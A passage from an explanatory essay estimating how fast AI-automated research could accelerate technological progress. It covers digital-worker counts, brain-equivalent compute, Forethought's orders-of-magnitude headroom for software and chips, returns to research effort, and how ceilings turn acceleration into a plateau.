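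Developers can also estimate the threshold from how much work existing models do, rather than from the brain. Epoch AI compared the number of tokens OpenAI's models could produce with the number needed for a day of human work. One conversion assumes that people think at 380 words a minute, and the other uses the number of tokens GPT-5 needs for tasks that take a programmer an hour. Combining the two gave an estimate of about 7 million digital workers, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 400,000 to around 300 million.

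This is about 60 times the brain-based figure of 116,000, although Epoch AI calls the difference 500-fold. The larger figure implies that each digital worker needs only 1.7 × 10^13 FLOP/s on average, near the bottom of Carlsmith's range. Today's models may need so little computation partly because they can't do everything a person can.

Chan and colleagues estimated their 20 million AI researchers in a similar way, assuming that expert-level AI costs no more to run than today's systems. If it costs 1,000 times as much, the estimate falls to 20,000, with a range of 2,000 to 200,000. That is still comparable to the thousands of human researchers at the leading companies, so running costs far above those assumed would weaken the feedback but not prevent it.

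Developers must also train a system before they can run it. A brain running at 10^15 FLOP/s would perform about 10^24 FLOP in 30 years. The largest known training run, for Grok 4, used about 500 times as much. If this estimate of the brain's speed is right, the main obstacle is that software learns less efficiently than people do. If the estimate is too low by a factor of 1,000, 30 years of human learning takes 10^27 FLOP, twice as much as Grok 4's training run.

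### How much room the feedback has

Forethought estimates the distance to physical limits for each source of progress, measured in effective compute:

| Source of progress | Orders of magnitude | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Software | about 12 | 40 |
| Chip technology | about 6 | 20 |
| Chip production with energy captured on Earth | about 5 | 17 |
| All three | about 23 | 76 |

Capturing all the energy the sun emits would add another nine orders of magnitude. Even without that, a 10^23-fold improvement would leave room for an enormous acceleration.

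The software estimate is the largest and the least certain. It starts from the 10^24 FLOP of human learning and assumes that GPT-6 would take 10^29 FLOP to train, based on the growth from GPT-2 to GPT-4. If each operation in GPT-6 were as useful as one in the brain, matching human efficiency would reduce the training compute by five orders of magnitude.

Forethought adds another four to ten orders of magnitude for improvements on the brain. People spend little of their lives in focused study, and they learn from far less data than would be ideal for a brain-sized network. Evolution was also limited to biological materials. The total is nine to fifteen orders of magnitude, with a midpoint of twelve.

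The assumed training run is about 200 times as large as Grok 4's. Starting from Grok 4's run instead would lower the midpoint from twelve to just under ten. The allowance for improving on the brain is even less certain, because nobody has built a learning system that efficient. The estimate for chips could also be about two orders of magnitude too high, because it ignores some losses.

Practical limits could be much lower than all of these. Forethought notes that diminishing returns or regulation could slow progress long before physics does. Suppose software improves only until it learns as efficiently as the brain, a 500-fold gain from Grok 4, while chips improve 200-fold and AI's share of present electricity production grows 100-fold, with no expansion of solar power. The combined gain would be ten-million-fold, or seven orders of magnitude instead of 23.

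Ord lists several reasons why progress might stop even lower. The best possible neural network may fall far short of the best possible algorithm. Training data may lack information that people never put into words. The first AI system in the loop may have flaws that its successors inherit, or the systems may become more complex and therefore harder to improve.

### How much room an acceleration needs

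The returns to research effort, r, determine how much of this room an acceleration needs. Suppose that research is fully automated and that doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. The growth rate of the technology A is then proportional to A^(1 − 1/r). For the growth rate to rise tenfold, A must improve by a factor of

10^(r/(r − 1))

The required improvement is therefore r/(r − 1) orders of magnitude:

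| r | Improvement needed for a tenfold pace |
|---|---|
| 1.1 | 11 orders of magnitude |
| 1.2 | 6 |
| 1.5 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 1.25, or 18-fold |

Ho and Whitfill's estimates of r for software range from 1.2 to 1.9. If they are right, a tenfold increase in pace requires between two and six orders of magnitude of improvement, well within Forethought's twelve. But if r is 1.1, it requires almost all twelve, and if r is below 1, as it may be when experiments need more hardware, no amount of improvement is enough. For CMOS chips, a 200-fold gain is enough only if r stays above about 1.8. The historical value of 5 is well above that, but the recent figure for transistor density, about 1, is too low.

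This formula overestimates the pace of progress near a ceiling because r cannot stay constant. Chan and colleagues point out that r must eventually fall below 1 as progress approaches physical limits. Suppose r starts at 1.5, the technology can improve a thousandfold, and growth slows towards the ceiling as on a logistic curve. Without a ceiling, the formula implies that progress would reach ten times its initial pace after a thousandfold improvement. With the logistic slowdown, progress peaks at 4.7 times its initial pace, after a 250-fold improvement, and then slows.

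The feedback could also end far below the ceiling, even if the ceiling is high. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives the example of the Xerox 914 photocopier, released in 1959. It saved trips to the library for researchers, including those at Xerox who were designing better photocopiers. This was a feedback loop, but it faded almost immediately because copying was a small part of their work. Similarly, the first AI researchers might build successors that perform twice as well, but those successors might then find only a 1.5-fold improvement, and so on.

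As one way to handle the unknown stopping point, the same paper considers a range of possible software improvement of five orders of magnitude, or about 17 doublings, and supposes that progress is equally likely to stop after any of them. On average it would stop about halfway, after a gain of roughly 300-fold. That is enough for a tenfold pace if r is 1.9, but not if r is 1.5. The equal odds only express ignorance, though, and an early stop would be more likely if the easiest improvements came first.

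### From faster growth to a plateau

Ord expects an acceleration to have four phases: exponential growth at a human pace (phase 0), a rising growth rate as AI shortens the generation time (phase 1), faster exponential growth once that time reaches its minimum (phase 2), and a plateau (phase 3).

A minimum generation time ends the acceleration in this curve, and a ceiling on the technology later ends the growth. The minimum generation time begins to matter gradually, so the growth rate rises more and more slowly towards the end of phase 1.

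Premise 4 requires the technology to reach its ceiling before phase 1 has raised the growth rate much. Suppose the first doubling takes two years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, down to a minimum of three months. Phase 1 then lasts three years and nine months, during which the technology improves 16-fold.

If growth follows a logistic curve and the ceiling is 200 times the starting level, growth will be 10 percent slower than it would be without a ceiling once the technology has improved 20-fold, only about a month into phase 2. The acceleration would still happen, but the fast exponential would hardly have time to appear. If the ceiling is a million times the starting level, growth doesn't slow by 10 percent until the technology has improved 100,000-fold, more than three years into phase 2.
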